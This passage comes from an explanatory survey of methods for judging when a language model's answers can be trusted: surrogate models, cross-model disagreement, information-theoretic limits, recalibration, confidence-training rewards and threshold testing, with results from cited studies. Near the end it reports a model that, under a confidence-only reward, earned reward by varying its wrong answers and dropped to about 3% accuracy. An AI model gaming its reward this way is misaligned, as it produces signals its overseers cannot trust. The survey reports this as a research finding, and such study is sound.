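The correlation between the two models' right answers is 0.36 in the example, close to the 0.39 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in the 2023 case. Given the real accuracies and that correlation, a signal that perfectly separated Llama's own right and wrong answers would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on GPT-4's answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it would be about 0.61. A signal could exceed these values, because confidence can also vary among the questions that the surrogate gets right. But they show how much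 a surrogate signal's AUROC depends on the overlap between the two models' errors.

### Learning from other models' records

A surrogate can do more if it reads the stronger model's answer and learns from examples of that model's successes and failures. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) collected eight open-weight models' answers to MMLU exam questions and used a judging model to mark them against the answer key. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict from a question and a response whether the response was correct. The tests covered models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families.

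The table shows AUROC on MMLU questions kept out of training. The "specialist" and "generalist" are both Qwen3-8B. The specialist was trained only on the target model's answers, and the generalist on answers from eight models, none of them Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper's main comparisons.

| Model that answers | Its own P(True) | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
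| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | – | 0.849 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The generalist did at least as well as the specialist in every comparison here, even for models it had never seen. Part of its lead could come from training on about eight times as many examples as each specialist. The gain over a model's own self-evaluation ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3 70B to 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, whose P(True) was already good.

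Xiao and colleagues argue that predicting correctness is a skill models share, and that a model has no special insight into its own answers. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own correctness and each other's. When the predictors could read the responses, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU, at 72% against 66%, so its knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than whose answers it was judging.

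They then hid the responses to make knowing the right answer less of an advantage. Llama's predictions of its own success were right 69.35% of the time, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's success 69.0%. A private signal should have given Llama a clear lead, but this test could easily have missed a modest advantage from self-knowledge. Llama got about 66% of MMLU questions right, so predicting success every time would have scored about 66%. Both predictors beat that by only about three percentage points, so neither had found much information that predicted success.

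In the version with responses, the responses averaged 198 tokens, and removing everything but the chosen letter made the predictions less accurate, so the wording carried information. An unsure model may hedge or explain itself differently, and a second model can learn to recognize those differences. If so, the second model's success doesn't show that the first had no information about its own reliability, because the text may have contained some of that information. These tests also used open-weight models, so they can't rule out better self-knowledge in frontier systems.

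The version of *Generalized Correctness Models* published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 is more cautious than the earlier one. Its abstract omits the statement that language models have little self-knowledge for predicting correctness, and its summary for general readers limits the finding to "several settings we test". It also adds tests on Spider, a set of database queries.

Moving to new questions caused more problems than moving to new models. A generalist trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA ranked answers about as well as a specialist trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specialist. Rescaling its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the error to 0.031.

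Another approach predicts the stronger model's success from the question alone. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a weaker open model's embedding of each question, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, and trained a small probe to predict from it whether a stronger closed model would answer correctly. With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA but 0.643 on MMLU.

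Training on the stronger model's record partly removes the limit in the two-by-two example. If most of the 25 questions that only the stronger model gets right are about chemistry, a probe can learn to expect success on chemistry questions even though the weaker model fails them. It can't predict successes that follow no pattern in the questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker model's size mattered less than how well its embeddings matched the stronger model's pattern of successes. The signal was weaker on questions that need a lot of reasoning and transferred poorly between datasets. An operator would therefore need marked answers from the frontier model on the kind of question the model will face. The original 2024 workshop abstract, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, reported "high accuracy" without that restriction.

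*Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) had already found that a predictor trained on one model's answers could estimate confidence in other models' answers to questions from the same dataset. But it also used models that are weak by current standards.

### Newer models also share a sense of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models for self-knowledge, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before each model tried a problem, they asked it whether it could solve it. On factual questions, one shared factor explained much of the variation in the replies. The models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

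If a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, the model should tend to outperform another on questions where it predicts it will succeed and the other predicts it will fail. On a factual test adapted from SQuAD, the rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance averaged only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. In mathematics some correlation remained, mostly between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Moran and Whiting traced this to reasoning models that often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. They don't count that as self-knowledge, though an operator could still use the signal.

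They also compared a model's own confidence with the consensus, the share of all the models that said yes. To measure a model's own confidence more finely, they asked it 20 times and took the share of yes replies. The table shows AUROC for predicting that model's success.

| Test | Model | Own confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (LegalBench) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
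| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Scientific code (SciCode) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Facts (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| Facts (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The consensus matched or beat the model's own confidence in every row. But Moran and Whiting chose models with middling accuracy and confidence for this comparison, leaving out GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A consensus may predict a typical model's errors better than those of the strongest one.

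Its value also came largely from questions where nearly all the models expressed the same confidence or had the same outcome. On SQuAD, the correlation between the shared confidence factor and the matching performance factor was 0.59 over all questions. It fell to 0.23 on contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% succeeded. On the olympiad problems, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation, so these drops exaggerate the problem, but contested questions are where an operator most needs to know which model to trust.

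### Comparing the models' answers

Another option is to compare the two models' answers and ignore the surrogate's confidence. In the two-by-two example, this would catch the frontier model's five errors on questions the surrogate gets right, because the answers would differ. If each question has one right answer and the models never make the same mistake, they agree only on the 55 questions both get right, and agreement has an AUROC of 0.84. If they give the same wrong answer to all 15 questions both miss, the AUROC falls to 0.47. So this method depends on whether the models give the same wrong answers, as well as on whether they fail on the same questions.

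*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, scoring how similar each pair of answers was in meaning. A model's self-disagreement is one minus the average similarity among its own answers. Its total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between its answers and the group's. Total uncertainty minus self-disagreement is the part that comes from disagreement between models.

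For example, suppose a model repeats the same answer every time, so its self-disagreement is 0, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to the group's. Judged by sampling agreement alone, the answer would look certain, but the total uncertainty is 0.7. Among the 5% of responses on which models agreed with themselves most, models disagreed with each other significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones.

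With ten samples for either measure, the total measure had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, but much smaller on TruthfulQA and school mathematics. On SimpleQA, the total measure raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still a weak signal, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

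Disagreement between models was most informative on datasets where the models got the same questions right. Across datasets, its AUROC correlated with that overlap at 0.72. When models succeed on different questions, the others often disagree with a model that is correct. The same happens when a question has many good answers, as with summaries. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may agree on their mistakes, which would make the total uncertainty too low.

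### Does a wider gap in capability weaken the method?

Suppose the stronger model in the two-by-two example improves from 80 right answers to 95, while the surrogate still gets 60. If all five remaining errors are on questions the surrogate also misses, the surrogate's AUROC is 0.82. If all five are on questions the surrogate gets right, its AUROC is 0.29, far worse than chance. The size of the capability gap therefore doesn't determine how well the signal ranks answers. But a wider gap does make the signal more wasteful to use, because even in the better case the operator would reject 35 right answers to catch five wrong ones.

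In the 2023 results, the AUROC of Llama's probability fell from 0.71 to 0.66 as the answering model's accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, which hints that a surrogate works less well for stronger models. The surrogate's advantage over stated confidence also shrank, but mostly because the stronger models' stated confidence was better. Three models are too few to separate the effect of the capability gap from other differences between them.

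The most recent test, *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, October 2026), applies surrogates to agents that call software functions or write code. The surrogate is given the agent's instructions and proposed action, then scores the action. One score, the verdict, is the probability the surrogate gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another is the likelihood it assigns to the action's details, such as the values passed to a function. A third measures how much the user's request raises that likelihood, because a common value such as a default may be likely whatever the user asked for.

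The agents included two sizes of a closed frontier model that the paper doesn't name. The table gives the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's best single score and of the agent's stated confidence on five of the tests.

| Test | Surrogate's best score | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (coding in simulated apps) | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| BFCL base (function calls) | 0.733 | 0.703 |
| Several calls at once | 0.662 | 0.577 |
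| NESTFUL (calls that use earlier results) | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| xLAM (easier function calls) | 0.760 | 0.710 |

These differences slightly overstate the surrogate's advantage, because they use its best score on each test. Across five datasets with 2,439 actions, the verdict alone beat stated confidence by only 0.022 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). The biggest advantage was on 139 difficult programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.598. But the surrogate there was a large open-weight model from the same line as one of the frontier agents in the study, so this isn't evidence that a much weaker model would do as well.

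The surrogate had a clearer advantage over sampling agreement. The closed agents repeated the same call 94% to 96% of the time, so agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. The surrogate's AUROC was 0.14 to 0.19 higher. On a family of open-weight agents whose calls varied more, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and the surrogate wasn't clearly better.

Some of the surrogate's advantage comes from access to token probabilities. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the judge but replaced its stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its verdict, AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. A frontier model's own probabilities might therefore work even better than the surrogate's, but outsiders can't test this.

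A wider gap would probably hurt some scores more than others. Using a 14-billion-parameter surrogate instead of the 32-billion one changed the AUROC of the likelihood score by less than 0.015. But the larger model's verdict was significantly better than the smaller model's in six of nine comparisons and significantly worse in none. Judging whether an action is correct seems to require some of the ability needed to choose it. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the likelihood score can rank wrong actions above right ones when the most ordinary-looking action is wrong.

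These results show that surrogates can still help with some closed frontier agents in 2026, though usually by less than the 2023 gain for GPT-3.5 would suggest. The study tested only one closed model family, and its surrogates differed in size by only about a factor of two. A direct test of the gap would use the same questions and the same surrogate for a series of frontier models from weak to strong, and none of these studies did that with 2026 models.

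### Similar answers, different reasons

A surrogate may predict a closed model's errors without explaining them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that give similar answers rely on the same parts of the input. It compared eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The study needed token probabilities, so the newest GPT model it included was GPT-4.1.

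For each question, the researchers measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" or "no", using the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the lean shifted. For the typical pair of models, one model's lean explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but its shifts explained only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts. The 45% fell to 17% when they deleted single words instead of sentences.

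Much of the 72% reflects agreement on the answer. If two models say yes to most questions whose answer is yes and no to most of the others, their leans will correlate even if their degrees of confidence don't. Among questions whose answer was yes, the typical figure was 50% for lean and 43% for shifts. Among those that both models got right, it was 21% for lean and 56% for shifts. Chlenski and colleagues therefore don't claim that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

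The 21% matters for error prediction because it means two models can both be right and still differ a good deal in confidence. A surrogate could still be useful, since it only has to give lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones, but the study didn't measure how well it did this. The overlap also depends on the task. On WinoGrande, one model's lean typically explained only 22% of the variation in another's.

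An operator could use Qwen to choose which of GPT-4o's answers to check even if the two models go wrong for different reasons, but using Qwen to explain which sentence misled GPT-4o requires the same sentence to have affected both. Qwen 2.5 14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time in the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47% of the time in the rest. Choosing the questions on which the surrogate was most confident did not raise the rate of correct identification for any of the 12 pairs of models tested, so a surrogate's confidence is no guide to when its explanation applies to the other model.

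## Can a confidence method create confidence the model lacks?

Judging an answer with a surrogate draws on a second model's knowledge. Most other confidence methods use only the model that gave the answer. They ask it the question again, ask it to check its answer, or transform numbers it has already produced.

A model that doesn't know an answer may still have a clear internal indication that it is guessing, and a confidence method could turn that indication into a good signal. This is harder when nothing in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

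### The limit on what a calculation can add

Let C be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let Z be everything a method can use: the question, the model's parameters and its internal states. A score S is any calculation on Z, possibly with the help of random numbers. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

I(S; C) ≤ I(Z; C).

Here I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that Dayan's score is based on. In words, a calculation can keep or lose information about correctness but can't add any.

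Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right from facts it has learned, gets 10 wrong because it has learned something false, and guesses wrongly on the other 30. An internal signal marks the guesses, but nothing in the questions or the model separates the 10 learned errors from the 60 correct answers. The best possible confidence score is then high on those 70 answers and low on the 30 guesses, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. No new prompt or formula can beat this. The ideal-observer ceiling is the same kind of limit for evidence that follows bell curves.

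Running the model for longer doesn't remove the limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to sampled answers. Given the question, the randomness in sampling is independent of the truth, so it can't add information about the truth. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning in a system that infers a pupil's misconception from one piece of work. However much the model writes about that work, its text can't add information about the misconception beyond what the work contains, though another answer from the pupil could.

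For isolated facts the limit can be severe. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) combines the inequality with a standard lower bound on the error rate, (H − I − 1)/log₂ n, where H is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, I is the information the model holds about it, and n is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 equally likely answers, H is about 10 bits. If the model holds one bit, it will be wrong at least 80% of the time, however long it reasons. The bound limits how often the answers can be right, but it doesn't prevent the model from recognising which facts it lacks.

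The inequality still allows large improvements, because it concerns the information that is present, and a method may use only part of it. In the example above, suppose the model states high confidence on 20 of its 30 guesses as well as on the other 70 answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence is then 0.625, and a method that used more of the same model's information could score 0.25 higher.

The loophole is even larger in mathematics. A well-posed problem determines its answer, so in principle the question alone contains all the information about whether a solution is right, but getting at that information takes computation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws this distinction, arguing that more search or a better representation can make more of a fixed body of information accessible without breaking the inequality. A proof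 checker is an extreme example. ChatGPT's forecasts about open conjectures were a weak guide to which ones it would settle, but a proof that passes a computer check leaves very little doubt that it is correct.

### Recalibration keeps the ranking

Recalibration rescales confidence scores, usually to bring them closer to accuracy. As with halving the scores of the ten example answers, AUROC can't change if the rescaling is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always stays higher. Halving made calibration worse, but squaring the four scores below brings average confidence closer to accuracy:

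| Answer | Original score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| wrong | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| right | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| wrong | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The right answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs both before and after, so AUROC stays at 0.75. Average confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.575, much closer to the accuracy of 0.5.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, count isotonic regression among the methods that don't change the ranking. This method fits a rising step function to answers already marked right or wrong. But its flat steps give different answers the same score, and these ties affect AUROC. In the table, AUROC would rise to 0.875 if the middle two answers shared a score, and fall to 0.625 if the top two did.

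Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a classifier, can also change how answers rank by confidence, but only if there are more than two options. It divides every logit by the same constant before converting them to probabilities. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one answer has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first answer ranks higher. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second does.

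Two answers swap order whenever the temperature at which they have equal confidence lies between the old temperature and the new one. Rabanser and Papernot therefore go too far when they argue that such swaps are very rare because equal confidence occurs only at isolated temperatures. Their experiments support the practical conclusion better. On image classifiers, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the models could abstain.

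Seifi and colleagues found something similar with models that answer questions about images. After they recalibrated every method using graded answers, calibration error was between 0.11 and 0.13 for all of them, the same as giving every answer the average error rate as its score. The methods still differed in how well they ranked answers.

### Which losses a better score can remove

Rabanser and Papernot compare a system that abstains with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. They divide the shortfall in selective accuracy into five sources.

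| Source of loss | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input doesn't settle the answer, or the labels are unreliable | Better or repeated labels |
| Model limits | The model falls short of the best possible predictor | A stronger model |
| Ranking error | The score accepts less reliable answers ahead of more reliable ones | A better score |
| Small samples | The threshold and accuracy estimates are imprecise | More marked answers |
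| Imperfect training and changed conditions | Training stops short, or new questions differ from earlier ones | Better training, adaptation to the new questions |

A better confidence score removes only the errors caused by ranking answers poorly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one group of 50 questions and 50% of another group of 50, and nothing separates right from wrong answers within either group. A selector that knew which answers were right could accept 50 with no errors, since 70 of the 100 are right. The best achievable score would accept the 50 answers in the more reliable group, for 90% accuracy. A poorer score that accepts 40 answers from that group and 10 from the other yields 82%. A better score can recover 8 points of that 18-point shortfall, but the other 10 require better answers or new information.

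The five parts add up to an upper limit on the shortfall, and one change can affect several of them, so they don't show exactly how much each contributes. Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to detect ranking error. If a separately trained predictor forecasts a model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence does, the confidence signal is missing information that would help rank the answers.

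### Reading out information the model already has

A better confidence method can't create information the model lacks, but it can recover a good deal that a poor signal misses. Seifi and colleagues show this with token entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is over possible next tokens. Their models produced answers at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on one token, so entropy was close to 0 for right and wrong answers alike.

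They then ran each question again at a temperature of 1 to measure the entropy, but kept the original answers. On short answers, the AUROC of the highest token entropy rose from 0.62 to 0.75, and the share of questions a system could answer at a 20% error rate rose from 32% to 49%. The best method on short answers had an AUROC of 0.76 but needed ten extra runs instead of one. AUROC rose by only 0.04 on sentence-length answers and 0.01 on longer ones, where a single uncertain token reveals less about whether the whole answer is right.

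Different uncertainty signals can also complement one another. Seifi and colleagues built a method that chooses between token entropy and self-evaluation according to the length of the answer. They then added a run in which the model could reply "UNKNOWN", and treated an answer as doubtful if the model switched to that reply. AUROC on short answers rose from 0.76 to 0.81, but coverage at a 20% error rate stayed at 49%. The extra flags seem to have moved errors down the confidence ranking without removing many from the top, where a strict threshold applies.

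Not every extra run justifies the compute it uses. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They made copies of each model using quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-bit copy answered each question. A coarser copy then read the same question, and the probability it gave to that answer served as the confidence signal.

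| Signal | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer, no extra run | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Probability from a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Probability from the 8-bit copy with the options in shifted order | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The 6-bit copy added almost nothing because its signal largely repeated that of the 8-bit copy. On the smaller model, its signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, compared with only 0.47 for the signal from shifting the options. Shifting probably reveals answers that depend on the order of the options, which the entropy of a single run can't show.

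Khan and T also tried adding random noise to the parameters instead of rounding them. At the one noise level they tested, the noisy copies were about as informative as the rounded ones. Random noise contains no information about any question, so the information from these copies must have come from the original parameters and the question. Too much disturbance ruins the signal. A 3-bit copy that answered almost at random disagreed most with confident answers, and one measure of its disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance.

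### Second Guess helps weaker models more

A method that compares two runs helped stronger models least, even though they may hold more information about their own errors. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked each multiple-choice question twice, once as usual and once with "I don't know" as an extra option. If the answer changed in any way, the system abstained.

The experiments covered four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. The main measure, composite risk, is the share of questions on which the system gives a wrong answer or withholds a right one. Second Guess lowered it from 40.3% to 29.4%, while self-evaluation lowered it to 32.6%. The models rarely chose "I don't know". On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen3-4B changed two of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to a different answer, right or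 wrong. The extra option therefore helped mainly by showing which answers were unstable.

The benefit shrank as accuracy rose. In a straight-line fit, the improvement fell by 0.47 points for each extra percentage point of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, which got about 32% of questions right on the hardest dataset, improved by more than 25 points. Qwen3-4B, which got about 85% right on the easiest, didn't improve.

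This counts against the idea that confidence methods help strong models most, but it doesn't show that the signal gets worse as models improve. The averages imply that Second Guess withheld about 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. If those shares were the same for every model, composite risk would fall by 0.50 − 0.66a, where a is accuracy. It would fall by 29 points at 32% accuracy and rise by 6 points at 85%. So even if the signal's quality stayed constant, the benefit would decline with accuracy more steeply than it did in the study, because stronger models have fewer wrong answers to withhold and more right ones to lose.

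After further training on the task, the improvement from Second Guess fell from 9.8 to 5.3 points for Qwen but rose from 9.5 to 10.8 points for Llama. The study is small, and the models answered without reasoning first, so it can't show how much the method would help a frontier model. Other methods have the opposite pattern. For instance, the AUROC of self-evaluation rose with model size in the image study by Seifi and colleagues.

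### Training the model to show its uncertainty

Training can create a useful signal that the original model lacked, because it produces a different model using outside information from the grades on the training answers. The original model's limit no longer applies, but the trained model still has its own limit on each new question.

Park and colleagues trained open-weight models with ESMA, an evolution strategy. They made copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scored each copy and moved the model towards the changes that scored best. Each copy answered trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, a yes-or-no question about whether it knew each answer. A copy earned two points for a right answer with "yes", none for a wrong answer with "yes", and one for any answer with "no".

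The table shows results for Qwen2.5, with the probability of "yes" as the signal. "Calibration training" is an existing method that trains a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy.

| Parameters | AUROC before | AUROC, calibration training | AUROC, ESMA | Accuracy before | Accuracy, ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 43% | 42% |
| 3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 36% | 51% |
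| 7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 50% | 61% |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose while accuracy fell slightly, so better answers can't explain that gain. Accuracy rose in the two larger models, which makes their AUROC gains harder to interpret. But guesses rarely succeed on free-answer questions like these, so a reduction in lucky guesses probably explains little of the change.

Calibration training cut calibration error from 61–80% to below 8%, but raised AUROC by only 0.03 or 0.04. The starting errors look too large for the accuracies in the table, since a model that is always fully confident and right half the time has an error of 50%. They may come from a different set of answers. Even so, the result is consistent with training that rescaled the model's confidence but did little to improve how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

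Rewarding right answers alone didn't produce the gain. Park and colleagues also calculated d′ from the yes-or-no replies, which is 0 when the replies carry no information about correctness. For the smallest model, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 with the full reward but only to 0.24 with a reward for correctness. When they rewarded the model only when its reply matched whether its answer was correct, it learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Slower training prevented this and gave a d′ of 0.65, but accuracy still fell to 36%.

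The improvement carried over to three new datasets of factual questions, where d′ rose by 0.15 to 0.90 for all three model sizes without further training. In another test, Park and colleagues taught the smallest model facts about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised saying whether it knew them. This suggests the model learned more than which familiar topics are easy. All these tests used short factual questions, though, so they don't show whether the skill would extend to coding or long reasoning.

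The 3-billion-parameter model ended with a d′ of 1.02, above the values for GPT-5.2 (0.94), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.68), none of which had this training. But it still answered only 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% to 93% for the closed models. An operator who wants high coverage with few errors would do far better with any of the three.

Training can also change the answers themselves so that agreement between them becomes more informative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight answers to each training question. Right answers earned one reward for being right and another for agreeing with the other samples, while wrong answers earned a reward for disagreeing.

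Suppose three of eight answers are right and the other five all give the same wrong answer. Yu and colleagues calculate confidence as e raised to minus the semantic entropy, which gives a confidence of 0.52 here. If training makes the five wrong answers all different, confidence falls to 0.19. The model is still right three times out of eight, but repeated errors no longer raise its confidence.

The table averages results over four sets of factual questions. The models trained on only one of them, HotpotQA.

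| Model | AUROC before | AUROC, reward for correctness only | AUROC, both rewards | Accuracy before | Accuracy, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 33.2% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 42.9% | 44.3% |

Average calibration error also fell, from 0.17–0.26 to 0.11–0.13. Accuracy changed little, so it can't account for the higher AUROC. On the three datasets the models hadn't trained on, AUROC rose by an average of 0.05 for Llama and Mistral and 0.08 for Qwen. On HotpotQA, which they had trained on, it rose by between 0.08 and 0.21, so part of the benefit was specific to the training data. AUROC also rose under four other ways of calculating confidence from the same samples.

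These figures describe confidence about a question as a whole, not about one particular answer, because a question counted as correct if at least half of 16 samples were right. Yu and colleagues also report that RLCR, a method for training stated confidence, improved average calibration but lowered AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.70. They judged RLCR on a single answer per question, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

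As with ESMA, the reward for confidence was harmful when used alone. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%, because the model could earn rewards by varying its wrong answers instead of finding the right one. Both methods change a model's parameters, so only the developer could apply them to a closed frontier model, and neither study tested them on one.

### Bringing in new information

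New information can supply confidence that the model lacks, because it can separate right answers from wrong ones when the model's internal signals are the same for both. In the 100-question example, suppose a search of reliable documents exposes five of the ten false beliefs. Giving those answers low confidence raises AUROC from 0.875 to 0.94. If the search also wrongly contradicts six of the 60 known answers, AUROC rises only to 0.89, so an unreliable source can cancel most of the benefit.

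The resulting confidence is a property of the whole system, not of the model alone. Park and colleagues make this point about retrieval, which can reduce errors and prompt more appropriate refusals without making the model better at assessing its own knowledge. The distinction matters for studying self-knowledge, but an operator deciding which answers to trust can use the signal either way.

Records of past answers, like those Xiao and colleagues used to train their predictors, help differently. They can show how to interpret a pattern, for example that a model's high-confidence answers are usually right on contract law but often wrong on tax law. They contain no evidence about whether the next answer is true.

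When another source is available, consulting it more often can be better than measuring doubt more precisely. Khan and T sent questions to the larger model when the smaller model's answers were doubtful. They measured resource use by the amount of parameter data the models had to read, which is 3.2 times as much for a run of the larger model as for a run of the smaller one.

| Strategy | Extra cost per question | Accuracy |
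|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 0 | 49.5% |
| Ask again with shifted options and average the results | 1.00 | 52.3% |
| Use the 6-bit copy to choose 20% for the larger model | 1.40 | 54.7% |
| Use entropy to choose 44% for the larger model | 1.40 | 59.3% |
| Use shifted options to choose 20% for the larger model | 1.64 | 56.7% |
| Use entropy to choose 51% for the larger model | 1.64 | 61.3% |

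Shifting the options gave a better signal than entropy and did better when both methods sent the same share of questions to the larger model. At equal total cost, entropy did better because it added no cost, leaving more of the budget for the larger model. Most of the gain came from the larger model's knowledge. Sending a random 51% of questions would have given about 58.7%, so choosing them by entropy added less than three points.

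The result comes from two very small models and a simulated cost. It also depends on having a clearly stronger model, which someone already using the best frontier model may not have. The new information would then have to come from elsewhere, such as documents, a code run, a proof checker or a subject expert.

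## How should a signal be tested on the frontier model itself?

An operator who has access to documents, a proof checker or an expert still has to decide which answers need them. Results from open-weight models can suggest which signals to try, but thresholds and rankings of methods don't reliably carry over. The operator can test the signals directly on the frontier model, using graded answers from the intended task.

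### The steps

1. Collect questions from the task, worded as users will word them, and mark the model's answers right or wrong. Include some questions that the model ought to decline.
2. Record several signals for the same answers, such as stated confidence, agreement over a few runs and a surrogate's probability. Add a trivial one, such as the length of the response, for comparison.
3. Split the questions at random into two halves, keeping all runs of a question in the same half.
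4. Choose a signal and a threshold on the first half.
5. Apply them unchanged to the second half, and measure coverage and selective accuracy there.

The test should include questions that the model should decline, because a high threshold may not filter out its answers to them. Madrid-García and colleagues found that, on the 18 rheumatology cases with no correct option, a threshold of 0.90 would have accepted at least one wrong answer from six of the nine model set-ups.

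Suppose the operator has 500 questions, and the chosen threshold accepts 150 of the 250 answers in the second half. Three of those 150 are wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective accuracy is 98%. But the error count could easily be this low by chance. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest error rate at which three or fewer errors would still occur 10% of the time, is 4.4%. This is a safer figure for planning than the observed 2%.

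Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use this bound to choose a threshold. They use the first half to propose thresholds, then test them on the second half from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if the upper bound on its error rate is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed, or abstains on everything if none did. If later questions come from the same population as the test questions, the true error rate will be within the target with at least 90% probability.

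Even if none of the accepted answers are wrong, the method needs 22 of them to show an error rate below 10%, 45 for below 5% and 230 for below 1%.

### Wrong answers are the scarce resource

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on whichever is rarer, right answers or wrong ones. For a strong model, that is usually the wrong ones. A formula published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982 gives the approximate standard error, SE, for an AUROC of A measured on R right and W wrong answers:

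SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

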